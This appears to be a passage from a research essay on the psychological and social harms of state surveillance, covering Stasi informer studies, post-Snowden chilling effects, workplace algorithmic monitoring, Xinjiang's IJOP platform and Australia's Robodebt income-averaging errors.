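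Several checks support a causal reading. Within the border pairs, informer density was unrelated to turnout, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. Adding the number of political arrests to the model hardly changed the results. Voter turnout was already lower in the more heavily watched counties in 1990, two years before citizens could read their files, so the effect came from living under the Stasi, not from later revelations about it. The gaps in income and unemployment opened only in the mid-1990s, which fits the idea that lost trust and interrupted education did their economic damage slowly. The effects were smaller among the respondents' children, born from 1974 onwards.

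But the comparison rests on only 14 districts, and informer density differed only somewhat more across district borders than within districts. The average difference between neighbours was 0.149 percentage points across a border and 0.121 inside the same district. Districts also differed in methods other than informers. Karl-Marx-Stadt had 11% of the population but about a third of all the citizens whom the Stasi kept under constant observation. If the districts with the most informers were also harsher in other ways, the estimates measure the combined effect of stricter Stasi methods, including sabotage.

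Every county had informers, so Lichter and colleagues could only compare more surveillance with less, not measure what the whole system did to East Germans. An average drop in trust of 0.098 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile, could come from slight wariness in nearly everyone or deep damage to a few. The results are strong evidence of lasting social harm, but the study did not measure mental health or suicide, so it provides no evidence about whether surveillance caused despair.

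### People repressed without prison

Clinicians have also studied people whom the Stasi singled out. In *Observed, pursued, disintegrated*, Spitzer, Ulrich and colleagues (2007) examined 74 people who had not been criminally prosecuted but had experienced measures such as observation, arranged failures at work and deliberate leaks about their private lives. They used a standardised psychiatric interview, which asks everyone the same questions so that the diagnoses are comparable. Sixty per cent had at least one mental disorder. Over their lifetimes, 38% had had an affective disorder such as depression, 28% a somatoform disorder (distressing physical symptoms that a medical condition does not fully explain) and 23% an anxiety disorder.

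These rates were above those of the general population and similar to those of former political prisoners, who had higher rates only of anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Long-term effects of political imprisonment* (1997) compared former prisoners with people of the same age and sex and also found more post-traumatic symptoms and anxiety disorders among the prisoners, regardless of the era in which they were persecuted. In *Visible wounds of invisible repression*, Marheinecke, Strauss and Engert (2023) argue that the health consequences of Zersetzung do not appear to differ from those of events that psychiatric manuals recognise as traumatic. Their article reviews earlier research without adding new data, and the higher rate of PTSD among prisoners somewhat weakens this claim. But they are still right that a person can become seriously ill after years of covert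 harassment, even if no single incident would qualify as a trauma.

The 60% figure is less reliable because people chose to take part. Former victims who are still suffering may be more eager to tell their stories, or may want a diagnosis to support a claim for compensation, which would raise the figure. Others may be too ill or too mistrustful to talk to a researcher, which would lower it. Comparing the figure with published rates for the general population cannot remove either bias.

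Researchers in Jena compared 49 former GDR citizens who reported at least two forms of soft repression with 51 who reported none, matched for age, sex and region. More than 30 years after the end of the GDR, the first group scored higher on questionnaires for depression, anxiety and trauma symptoms. Their blood also contained more interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation that doctors associate with chronic stress. The groups did not differ in a second marker of inflammation or in the length of their telomeres, the protective chromosome ends that shorten with age.

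In 2026 Marheinecke and colleagues published a stress test of the same people, who gave a mock job interview and then did mental arithmetic in front of two stony-faced observers. The repressed group said they felt more stressed overall than the comparison group did. But cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in 72% of the repressed group and 65% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heart rates did not differ.

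The study probably understates the harm, because many of the worst-affected people never took the test. Twenty of the 49 people in the repressed group dropped out or had to be left out, compared with four of the 51 others. Of the 20, ten had a physical illness, and ten declined because they felt too unstable or for other personal reasons. They had experienced no more repression than the rest of their group, but they had far more symptoms of depression, anxiety and trauma. The 29 who took the test were about as healthy as the comparison group. Screening had already excluded 12 people from the repressed side and one from the other because of current mental illness. The laboratory, a bare, dark basement room, brought back Stasi interrogations for some early participants, so the team moved the test to a larger, brighter room.

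*The impact of political marginalization in the former German Democratic Republic* (McLaren, Fleischer and colleagues, 2025) used a health study of randomly selected Leipzig residents, so its participants were not recruited as victims. Of 2,875 people, 230 reported political persecution, imprisonment or disadvantages because of their beliefs. Compared with 230 others of similar age and sex, the men in this group scored 0.6 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale, and the women scored 2.1 points lower on a life satisfaction scale that runs from 5 to 35. The men's life satisfaction and the women's anxiety did not differ significantly. The significant differences are modest, as one would expect when persecution is defined to include any disadvantage.

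Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,805 people who had grown up in the GDR. Fifteen per cent said they had personally experienced repression, and 21% of these had been in psychotherapy since reunification, compared with 9% of those who reported no repression. The survey counted fear of being watched or arrested as repression, so some of the 15% may never have been targets. Whether people enter therapy also depends on their willingness to seek help, not just their need for it. Still, two surveys that did not set out to recruit victims found effects in the same direction as the clinical studies, though the Leipzig figures suggest that the average effect is much smaller than a clinical sample implies.

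### Suicide and suicidal thoughts

These studies provide less evidence of a link between the Stasi and the wish to be dead than one might expect from the history. The depression questionnaires used by the Jena team and by Kaufmann and colleagues each include a question about suicidal thoughts, but both teams worked with total scores. Their results therefore do not show how many people wished to be dead or whether repressed people did so more often. Spitzer and colleagues report high rates of depression, which often brings such thoughts, but a diagnosis does not show that a particular person had them.

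The GDR had one of the highest suicide rates in the world. The historian Udo Grashoff studied several thousand of these deaths and concluded that the dictatorship was largely not to blame. Saxony and Thuringia, which became the south of the GDR, already had unusually high rates in the nineteenth century. Political pressure clearly played a part in some deaths, but the national rate cannot show how many.

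A better test would use Lichter and colleagues' method to compare suicide rates in neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. It would measure only the effect of somewhat more surveillance, but it would account for regional traditions much better than a comparison between countries does.

### Watching without sabotage

None of the East German evidence separates the effect of being watched from the effect of what the Stasi did next. The repressed group in Jena included only people who had experienced at least two measures, such as surveillance and harassment at work. Someone who lost a career and two close friends has reasons to be depressed even if nobody tapped their telephone. Many people whom the Stasi watched learned of it only when they read their files in the 1990s. To isolate the effect of being watched, researchers need cases in which people know about the surveillance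 but nobody acts against them.

The American whistleblower Edward Snowden provided one in June 2013, when he revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, used the date as a dividing line in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles on subjects connected with terrorism, based on keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and counted their monthly views from the start of 2012 to August 2014. His method, an interrupted time series, fits a line to the months before the event and another to the months after:

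views = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀).

Here t is the month, t₀ is June 2013, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. c measures any sudden jump or drop, and d measures any change in the slope. Penney found that readership, which had been rising slowly, dropped immediately and then kept falling. Estimates of the decline range from around 20% to nearly 30%, depending on the articles and months compared.

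The design can't rule out the influence of other events at about the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 led many people to look up information about terrorism, and some of the later decline might be that interest fading. But the rise of Islamic State in 2014 should have pushed the numbers up, and they kept falling. Comparison articles on other subjects did not show the same pattern, which strengthens Penney's case.

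Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar result with Google searches. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government, and compared search volumes before and after June 2013. Volumes for the terms rated risky fell by a few per cent relative to the others. This comparison is tighter than Penney's because the less risky terms act as a control for general changes in searching. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell. This drop matters more for despair than the drop in reading about terrorism, because people who are ashamed or ill often search for help before they ask anyone for it.

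Neither study followed individuals, so nobody knows who stopped reading, how they felt about it or whether they found the information elsewhere. The harm to most of them was probably small, perhaps an article left unread. Penney worries about the damage to public life when millions of people each hold back a little in this way.

In an experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed about 250 people a news story about US air strikes and reminded some of them that the NSA might be monitoring what they did online. People who received the reminder and believed that most others disagreed with them became less willing to speak up. The effect was strongest among those who thought surveillance was justified, who seem to have taken the reminder as a cue to fit in. Fear of punishment explains this less well, since supporters of surveillance presumably have the least to fear from it.

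### Human and algorithmic watchers

The Stasi's informers were people, but software will do most of the watching in future. In 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek ran four experiments with almost 1,200 participants to test whether this makes a difference. In the first, people recalled times when a person or software had monitored them. In the next two, participants had to come up with ideas, for a theme park for example, while either a research assistant or an AI system supposedly watched them and then told them to try harder. In the fourth, 814 people were asked to imagine working in a call centre that analysed their calls.

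People under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy than people under human surveillance. They also complained more and were more inclined to resist or quit. In one experiment, over 30% criticised the AI monitoring, while only about 7% criticised the human monitoring. People who thought software was watching them also produced fewer ideas. In the call-centre scenario, most of the aversion went away when the company said it would use the monitoring only to help employees improve, not to judge them.

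These experiences were brief and mild, and the largest experiment used an imagined scenario. Comparing watchers also cannot show the total effect of surveillance, because both groups were watched.

Later work has tested the explanation for these results more than the results. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) three times surveyed 435 people who do small paid tasks online. They argue that workers react to losing the context of their work. For example, software records that somebody was slow but not that the instructions were confusing. That would fit the results of Schlund and Zitek, who suggested letting people add an explanation to what the software records. But the survey covered workers already managed by algorithms, so it cannot confirm that people object to software more than to a human supervisor.

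Several recent studies have found people quite willing to take advice from software, especially if they have not seen it make mistakes or if they keep some control over the decision. Psychologists had previously thought that people distrust algorithms by default. Advice differs from surveillance, but these findings suggest that people object mainly to software that evaluates them without considering their input, and a human watcher who does the same may provoke a similar reaction. Studies of employees are needed to show what stress such monitoring causes in real jobs.

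### Conformity or adaptation

Penney has built these findings into a wider theory, which he and Bruce Schneier apply to AI in Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026). Lawyers traditionally attributed the chilling effect to fear of punishment. In Penney's account, people also look for cues about how to behave, and when they feel watched they move towards what seems normal and safe. Four things strengthen the effect: surveillance itself, messages or penalties aimed at the individual, uncertainty about the rules, and the authority of whoever is watching. These add up, so a system that combines all four should have the strongest chilling effect.

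They argue that AI makes the combination possible for the first time. A system could notice someone littering, identify the face, add the offence to an official record and tell the person at once. They describe the case of Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a crossing, and a large screen displayed his name, face and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

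Penney and Schneier's most original argument is that if AI surveillance prevents people from experimenting with how they live, social progress becomes impossible. In many countries, gay relationships went from illegal and widely condemned, to accepted but still illegal, and finally to legal and accepted. Penney and Schneier believe this could happen only because some people lived as they wanted before the law allowed it, and others saw that it did no harm. Perfect enforcement would have stopped this change at the first stage.

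East Germany supports part of this. The more heavily watched counties saw a loss of political interest, the sort of withdrawal the theory predicts, and it lasted for years after anyone had reason to be afraid. But "impossible" is too strong. The GDR stopped criminalising sex between adult men in 1968, a year before West Germany did, although the Stasi later spied on the gay groups that formed in the 1980s. And in autumn 1989 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in one of the world's most closely watched countries, and the regime fell. Penney and Schneier would answer that the Stasi's methods look archaic beside AI. They may be right, but their argument then depends on a level of enforcement that no state has yet reached, so we can't tell from history what would happen under it.

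A more common objection is that most people adapt. They know that companies and governments collect their data, and they carry on. Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues ran an unusually long test of this in Finland. Ten households lived for six months with cameras and microphones in their homes, while the researchers also logged their computers, phones and television. Participants disliked parts of it, and some changed their habits to keep certain things out of view, but most gradually got used to it, even those who opposed surveillance. However, they had volunteered, could leave whenever they wanted, and had no reason to fear what the researchers would do with the recordings.

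As with inferences from chatbot conversations, people's acceptance of surveillance depends on who is watching. In *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts*, Liu found that context affected how people judged surveillance, and that political views affected how much privacy concerns reduced their acceptance. Accepting advertising cookies therefore doesn't imply accepting a police file.

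Adaptation has a deeper problem as a defence of surveillance. Someone who has stopped searching for certain words or telling political jokes may feel comfortable because they no longer do anything the watcher would object to. A survey that asks only about comfort would count this person as evidence that surveillance is harmless. But adaptation is a serious objection to the fear that monitoring could make people want to die, because people who adjust their behaviour and then feel at ease have lost some freedom but are not in despair.

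In the Jena study, Marheinecke and colleagues could not explain why some people had recovered and others with similar experiences had not. They hypothesize that people found it harder to adapt when they could not see why the Stasi had targeted them. In this account, these people were left with confusion, self-doubt and shame, while dissidents who knew that they were opposing the state could expect trouble and see it as part of a struggle they had chosen. The hypothesis still needs testing, but if it is right, it is directly relevant to automated systems, because people whom software flags for a statistical pattern usually have no idea why.

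## Xinjiang's predictive policing platform

Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Its government built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a central computer system that police have run since about 2016. The system gathers records about residents and sends officials the names of people it treats as suspicious, who are rarely told why. Officials sent many of these people to what the government called political education camps, which held up to a million people by credible estimates.

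The most detailed account of how the platform works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the IJOP, and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. The team had no password, so it never saw live data or the central computer. Its evidence is strong on what the app instructed officials to ask and record, but much weaker on how the central system selected targets.

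### Everyday behaviour as a warning

The platform drew on street cameras, some of which recognised faces or worked in the dark, and on devices that read the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also received data from checkpoints, the entrances to housing compounds and schools, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. Officials visited homes and entered other personal details, including height, blood type, bank account, car colour and political affiliation. The platform linked each person's records through their national identity card number.

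The IJOP then searched for deviations from what it classified as normal. The app's forms show what officials had to do about some of them.

| Source of the data | What raised a flag | What the official had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations, which read number plates and identity cards | The person buying fuel is not the car's registered owner | Whether the driver had borrowed, bought, rented or hired the car |
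| Electricity meters | A household uses an "unusual" amount of power | Whether the cause was new appliances, building work, farming or tools with no household use |
| Phone location | A phone drops out of the system's sight ("off-grid") | Why it disappeared |
| Border records | Someone stays abroad "too long" | Why they left, whom they know abroad and what is on their phone |
| Phone accounts | A person's relative gets a new number | Why the relative wanted one |

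The app also listed 36 types of people who needed special attention. Some had a plausible connection with violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives. But the list also included people who seldom used their front door, people who had stopped using a smartphone, and people who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Officials had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a person's online activity.

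Many weak criteria together catch a large part of any population. Suppose that each of the 36 types fitted 2% of harmless people, and that the types were independent of one another. The share of harmless people who fitted at least one would be

1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 52%.

The real types overlap, and the 2% is invented, but the calculation explains how a list of oddities can put half a town under suspicion. The IJOP could also flag people for investigation merely because a relative had gone abroad or could not be reached.

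The IJOP's consequences fell mainly on Turkic Muslims, although most of its criteria mention neither ethnicity nor religion and Human Rights Watch thinks it collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six surveillance systems from different countries, reports that some cameras feeding the IJOP ran software designed to pick out Uyghur faces.

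### From a flag to a camp

When the platform flagged someone, a local official received an "investigative mission" on their phone. The official visited or questioned the person, chose an explanation from a drop-down menu, and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed a police investigation. Police could then interrogate the person, who had no right to a lawyer. Officials also weighed the flag with other information when deciding whether to send the person to a camp. No court or prosecutor appears to have taken part.

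Some checkpoints had "data doors" that secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones as they walked through. When the system matched someone to its list, the app directed officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

According to one of the China Cables, internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, at the height of the campaign. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

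The platform still needed many people to carry out surveillance. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials into homes and villages to watch people, roughly one for every 65 Turkic Muslims if all the officials served at once. In East Germany, the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 200 inhabitants. The software directed the officials and also monitored them, through an app that scored how well they completed their tasks.

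An official who checked the platform's flags told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that officials at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or sent money to a banned group. Later, each area received a quota, and they arrested people almost at random, including drunks, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy. By then the officials were also too tired to check flags properly. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in his fields all week and write down yes. These careless checks probably protected some people. The official could not say whether they came from conscience or exhaustion, but in either case the protection depended on having a human do the checks.

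### Fixed rules and learned models

CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the IJOP, announced in 2016 that it would build a program to predict terrorism from everyday behaviour. Human Rights Watch examined the app and found that much of the system seemed to consist of simpler if-then rules written by a programmer, such as one to investigate a driver who is not the vehicle's registered owner. The group could not tell how much the central computer also used statistical methods.

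Peripheral parts of the system certainly used machine learning. The app checked people against their identity photographs using facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, and cameras recognised faces and number plates. There were also plans to extend the use of machine learning. Researchers from CETC and the Xinjiang police published an article on using electricity consumption to predict how much of a threat people posed, and in 2017 CETC opened a laboratory with the police to study patterns in whom people met and where they went. It is not known whether the IJOP used any of this work.

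Seven years later, Sania and colleagues also conclude that advanced computer vision collects the data while simple rules determine whom officials detain. However, one of their two sources for this is a 2018 county government post that Human Rights Watch had already used, so they do not independently confirm it. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), instead describe the platform as a form of predictive analytics. The government did aim to detain people before they did anything, but nobody has shown that the IJOP estimated a probability from past cases, so "predictive" describes the platform's purpose better than its known method.

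Whether a system uses a trained model or a fixed rule affects which remedies could work. Better data might improve a model trained on police files, which makes mistakes when the files are wrong, as in the customs example. But a fixed rule can be right every time about the fact it checks and still be useless as a sign of danger. Officials chose the wrong rules, and no audit of the software would have corrected that.

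### Four phone calls from a sister

The case of a woman whom Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) calls Ms. T shows how this worked. Her name is in a spreadsheet entitled "List of IJOP Trainees", which an anonymous source in Xinjiang sent to Radio Free Asia. It lists more than 2,000 people whom officials in part of Aksu prefecture detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, with the reason given for each detention.

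The entry for Ms. T gives the reason for her detention as "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the file recorded their length to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached Ms. T's sister. Police had questioned Ms. T about this sister around the time of her detention. The sister has had no direct contact with the family since, but she later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. The sister believes the work is forced, and notes that Ms. T had been training for a different career before her detention.

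The IJOP correctly recorded that the calls took place. They seemed sinister only because a rule treated a foreign number as a warning sign.

Human Rights Watch tested the list in several ways. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on it as close relatives, and 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers were linked to accounts on the messaging app WeChat, most of which apparently belonged to Uyghurs from Aksu. The list is probably genuine, though it comes from one place and may not represent the whole region.

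The list also allows a rough check on the government's claim that it targeted terrorists "with precision". Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detentions, a little over 200 people. Four in five of those people were on the list because they were related to someone else. That leaves about 40 people, or 2% of the list, whom officials accused of downloading or sharing extremist material themselves. No entry records an accusation of committing or planning violence.

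*The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) analyses a second leaked file, which covers decisions to release internees. The 137-page document from Karakax county gives details of more than 3,000 Uyghurs, including the reasons for interning 311 of them. Zenz, a German anthropologist at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, draws openly hostile conclusions about China, but the entries themselves are clear. The Japan Times (2020) lists some of the reasons: "untrustworthiness", "religious behavior", having too many children and "having family members abroad". Officials presumed that internees were guilty, and before releasing them also assessed their families' conduct.

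### Detention and family separation

Detention was the most direct harm. Human Rights Watch documented torture and mistreatment in custody, and many people did not go home when the camps emptied. In evidence to the German parliament, Zenz cites a growing number of reports from 2019 onwards that courts had sentenced a substantial number of camp inmates to prison, often for long terms.

The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Fading Ties* (2026) describes families who have been out of contact with relatives abroad for ten years or more because people in Xinjiang fear the consequences of answering a call. Ms. T's case shows that this fear is reasonable. The Uyghur Human Rights Project also cites the Xinjiang Victims Database, an independent collection of cases, which by October 2025 listed 8,228 people with friends or relatives overseas. In 304 of these cases, "having relatives abroad" was the recorded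 reason for sending the person to a camp. Elijan Anayat, a spokesman for the Xinjiang government, has replied that Chinese law protects citizens' freedom of communication.

Former detainees remained under surveillance after their release. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre for "disturbing social order". For a week after his release he could go anywhere. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre, and the police told him to stay out of public places. When he protested that they had let him go because he was innocent, an officer explained that the list changed every day. After another alarm at a checkpoint, Alim stayed at home for weeks and stopped going even to the internet cafés where he used to play games with a friend.

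Another man, Nur, said his relatives' identity cards had set off alarms ever since the police took him away. The alarms were public, unlike the Stasi's sabotage, but the reason for them was still secret.

Ehmet (a pseudonym) left a detention camp in 2017 and found he could not get through checkpoints to leave his home area. The police said he was on a blacklist and refused him a permit, although he told them he had children and needed to travel. He grew angry and told them to kill him or imprison him, or he would kill himself. They eventually let him leave.

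Ehmet's account is the most direct evidence connecting the system's restrictions with a wish to die, but it is weak. He was recalling what he had shouted at officials during an argument, which may have expressed a settled wish, a moment of desperation or an attempt to make them give way. He had also been in a camp, so the restrictions may not have been the only cause. His account does show that being unable to move, with no reason given and no way to appeal, could seem to him as bad as prison.

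### Surveys of Uyghurs abroad

Independent researchers cannot survey people in Xinjiang, so the statistics come from exiles. Erkuygur, Akbay-Safi and Senay surveyed 264 Uyghurs in various countries online in October and November 2022 for *Prevalence and Predictors of Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms among Uyghurs Abroad* (2023). Using the Harvard Trauma Questionnaire, a standard checklist for refugees, they found that 44% had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder. For comparison, a 2009 review by Zachary Steel and colleagues of surveys among refugees and other people affected by war put the average rate of the disorder at about 31%.

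People whom the Chinese authorities had intimidated or bothered had more symptoms, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.137), corresponding to about 2% of the variation in symptoms. Worry about family also predicted symptoms. The questionnaire was voluntary and relied on self-reports, so the 44% is not a count of diagnoses and may be too high or too low for Uyghurs abroad in general.

Memet Imin, a Uyghur medical researcher in New York, informally surveyed Uyghurs overseas in 2018 and 2019. About one in four said they had experienced suicidal thoughts, according to Turkistan Times' *'A Daily Cloud of Suffering'*, a copy of a 2021 New York Times article. Many also reported insomnia, agitation and trouble working. In surveys coordinated by the World Health Organization in 17 countries, about 9% of adults had seriously considered suicide at some point in their lives. The gap is large, but the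 surveys used different questions, and people in distress may have been more eager to answer Imin's.

Interviews help explain why exile did not bring relief. Ilshat Hassan, an IT professional in Virginia with anxiety and depression, had received threats because he campaigned for Uyghurs. In Churchill's *'Psychological torture'* (2020), he said that he and his wife had feared he might one day harm himself. In The New Arab's *'Free physically but spirit still imprisoned'*, others in exile describe feeling guilty that they are safe. Some avoid seeking help because of the stigma of mental illness.

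*Creating a Safe Space for Uyghur Women Human Rights Defenders* (Wenzel and Schulze, 2024) analyses interviews with ten exiled women. Police jailed one of them, then a student, for refusing to take off her headscarf. After her release she noticed someone following her and learned that dormitory staff had helped to arrange it. She said it left her with anger and hatred, not fear. A Uyghur advocacy organisation paid for the study, and interviews with ten volunteers cannot show how common such experiences are.

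None of this evidence can separate the effects of surveillance from those of detention. The IJOP covered everybody in Xinjiang, so there is no unwatched group to compare with, and the exiles in the surveys had also lost relatives, homes and careers. Detention harms people even without such a platform. *What has been the impact of western governments' laws and policies* (2025), a review of research on asylum seekers and refugees, covers eight studies of immigration detention in Western countries, all of which found damage to mental health. Researchers could better separate the two effects by comparing former detainees whose cards set off alarms with those whose cards did not. They would need access to Xinjiang, and the people they interviewed would need to be safe afterwards.

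### The government's case and the UN's findings

The Chinese government describes its policy as a response to terrorism. Xinjiang did suffer serious violence, including a 2014 market bombing in the regional capital, Urumqi, that killed 39 people, not counting the attackers. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. It calls the camps vocational training centres where people learned Chinese, law and practical skills, and it announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. Mind Matters' *China* (2020) reports that the state newspaper Global Times dismissed the Karakax List as the "over-hyped" work of an "anti-China scholar".

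The government's best argument for the platform is that it has reported no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2017. The authorities control the information anyone would need to check this claim. Even if it is true, the platform may not be the reason, because the authorities also interned hundreds of thousands of people, confiscated passports and put many more police on the streets. Rules about electricity meters and front doors also seem unlikely to have contributed much.

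The UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, based on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the camps or other facilities. It concluded that officials had detained people arbitrarily and on a large scale, at least from 2017 to 2019, that allegations of torture were credible, and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. None of the former detainees interviewed had been free to leave. The office had no access to the camps, so it could not confirm whether they had closed. China said the assessment was based on disinformation.

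### The system since the camps

Mass internment wound down after 2019, but detentions continued. In *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, an opinion column, Zenz writes that in early 2023 officials in the region's Uyghur heartland received quotas for short-term detentions, and that they filled them by searching the previous ten years of residents' lives for acts of disobedience. Stored data makes such searches easy, and acts nobody minded at the time can become offences later. The Aksu List already included a man officials had detained partly because he studied the Quran in the mid-1980s.

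Sania and colleagues, who did most of their research in the summer of 2025, count the IJOP among the systems still expanding. By 2020, officials were also using it to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan they used it to choose people politically reliable enough for "labor transfer", a programme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion.

Language models could do some of the work that tired officials left undone. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user with apparent links to a Chinese government body. The user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records and give early warning of their movements. OpenAI saw only the request, not a working system. Two months later the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described Chinese work on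 language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion. Some agencies have gone beyond proposals, such as the Chinese office that used Claude for its work on religious affairs. None of this shows that the IJOP now uses a language model.

The technology has also spread. In January 2020 CETC won a contract worth almost $43 million to build a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. More than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, in September 2025 showed that it had sold Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar systems for monitoring and blocking internet traffic, and had also worked in Xinjiang. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy facial recognition from China in years of unrest. These foreign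 customers bought components, but running something like the IJOP also takes compulsory identity checks, home visits and a police force that answers to no court.

### Sanctions, export controls and import bans

Foreign restrictions began with the platform's suppliers. In August 2018 the United States restricted exports to CETC and the subsidiary that developed the app, on grounds of national security. In October 2019 it extended the restrictions to the Xinjiang police and eight technology companies, including Megvii and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, because of human rights abuses. American companies need a licence to sell certain technology to these organisations, and the government will often refuse one.

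The export controls did not stop the platform. CETC won the Yinchuan contract 17 months after its own listing, and Hikvision's annual revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. Part of the reason may be that a system of fixed rules needs databases, phones and officials, not scarce foreign chips. Controls on advanced chips could matter more if the police come to depend on language models.

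Pressure on individual companies has had some results. Thermo Fisher Scientific, an American company whose machines Xinjiang's police had used to process residents' DNA, announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling and servicing them there. Two years later, The New York Times found that Chinese resellers were still supplying such equipment to the region's police. Hikvision reported in late 2024, years after the cameras were installed, that it had pulled out of contracts held by five Xinjiang subsidiaries that the United States had blacklisted the year before.

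In July 2020 the United States froze the assets of Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party secretary who led the crackdown, and in March 2021 the European Union, Britain and Canada sanctioned other officials. The sanctions came after mass internment had begun to wind down, so they cannot have caused that change. The leaks and publicity of 2018 and 2019 could have contributed, as could the government's own plans, but nobody outside the leadership knows which mattered more. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN human rights office's findings.

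Since June 2022, American customs officers have had to presume that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, and they have stopped thousands of shipments. A European ban on products made with forced labour, without that presumption, will apply from December 2027. These laws may make schemes like the one in Turpan less profitable, but they give the police no reason to collect less data.

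Barez and colleagues propose technical defences that people could use themselves, such as software that scrambles a face in a photograph or disguises internet traffic. They concede that encryption cannot help where the state makes people install cameras. Avoiding surveillance was also risky in Xinjiang, where the police treated using a VPN, often switching off a phone or giving up a smartphone as grounds for suspicion.

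## Automated fraud detection in Australian and Dutch welfare

Automated monitoring has harmed people in democracies as well as under the dictatorship in Xinjiang, where the police answered to no court. Australia and the Netherlands have independent judges, a free press and ombudsmen, yet both governments used linked records to accuse large numbers of innocent people of taking welfare money they were not entitled to, and both took years to stop. People who claim a benefit have to disclose their income, household and address, which officials can compare with tax and other records.

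### How averaging created debts

Australia pays unemployment benefit and most other income support fortnightly. Claimants report their earnings for each fortnight, and Centrelink, the government's benefits service, reduces the payment as their earnings rise. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker, but only as a yearly total. Officials had long compared the two sets of records. When the figures disagreed, staff investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. These checks limited the department that ran Centrelink to about 20,000 cases a year.

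In 2015 the Australian government began to automate its checks of welfare recipients' income, and by late 2016 it was starting about 20,000 a week. Software compared the income a person had reported to Centrelink with the tax office's total. If the two differed, the government wrote to ask the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or could not give details for each fortnight, the software spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

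The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, made errors when someone's income had changed during the year. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then is out of work and on benefits for the other 13, when she truthfully reports no income. The software divides her $26,000 for the year by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she told Centrelink she had earned nothing.

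| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights, in work | Last 13 fortnights, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $529 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None claimed | $6 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $523 |

The benefit figures roughly follow the rules for a single jobseeker in late 2016. Such a person could earn $104 without losing anything, then lost 50 cents for each dollar up to $254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of $1,000 therefore reduced the payment by

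0.50 × 150 + 0.60 × 746 = $522.60.

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to about $6,800, and the department often added a 10% penalty. The errors in the two halves of the year do not cancel out, because averaging understates her income only for the months she worked, when she claimed no benefit.

Averaging gave the right answer for steady earnings, and it could even favour a claimant with small, irregular ones. The software spread earnings only over the employment dates the employer supplied, so exact dates would have protected the woman in the example. But some employers entered the whole tax year, and even exact dates did not help casual workers whose hours varied.

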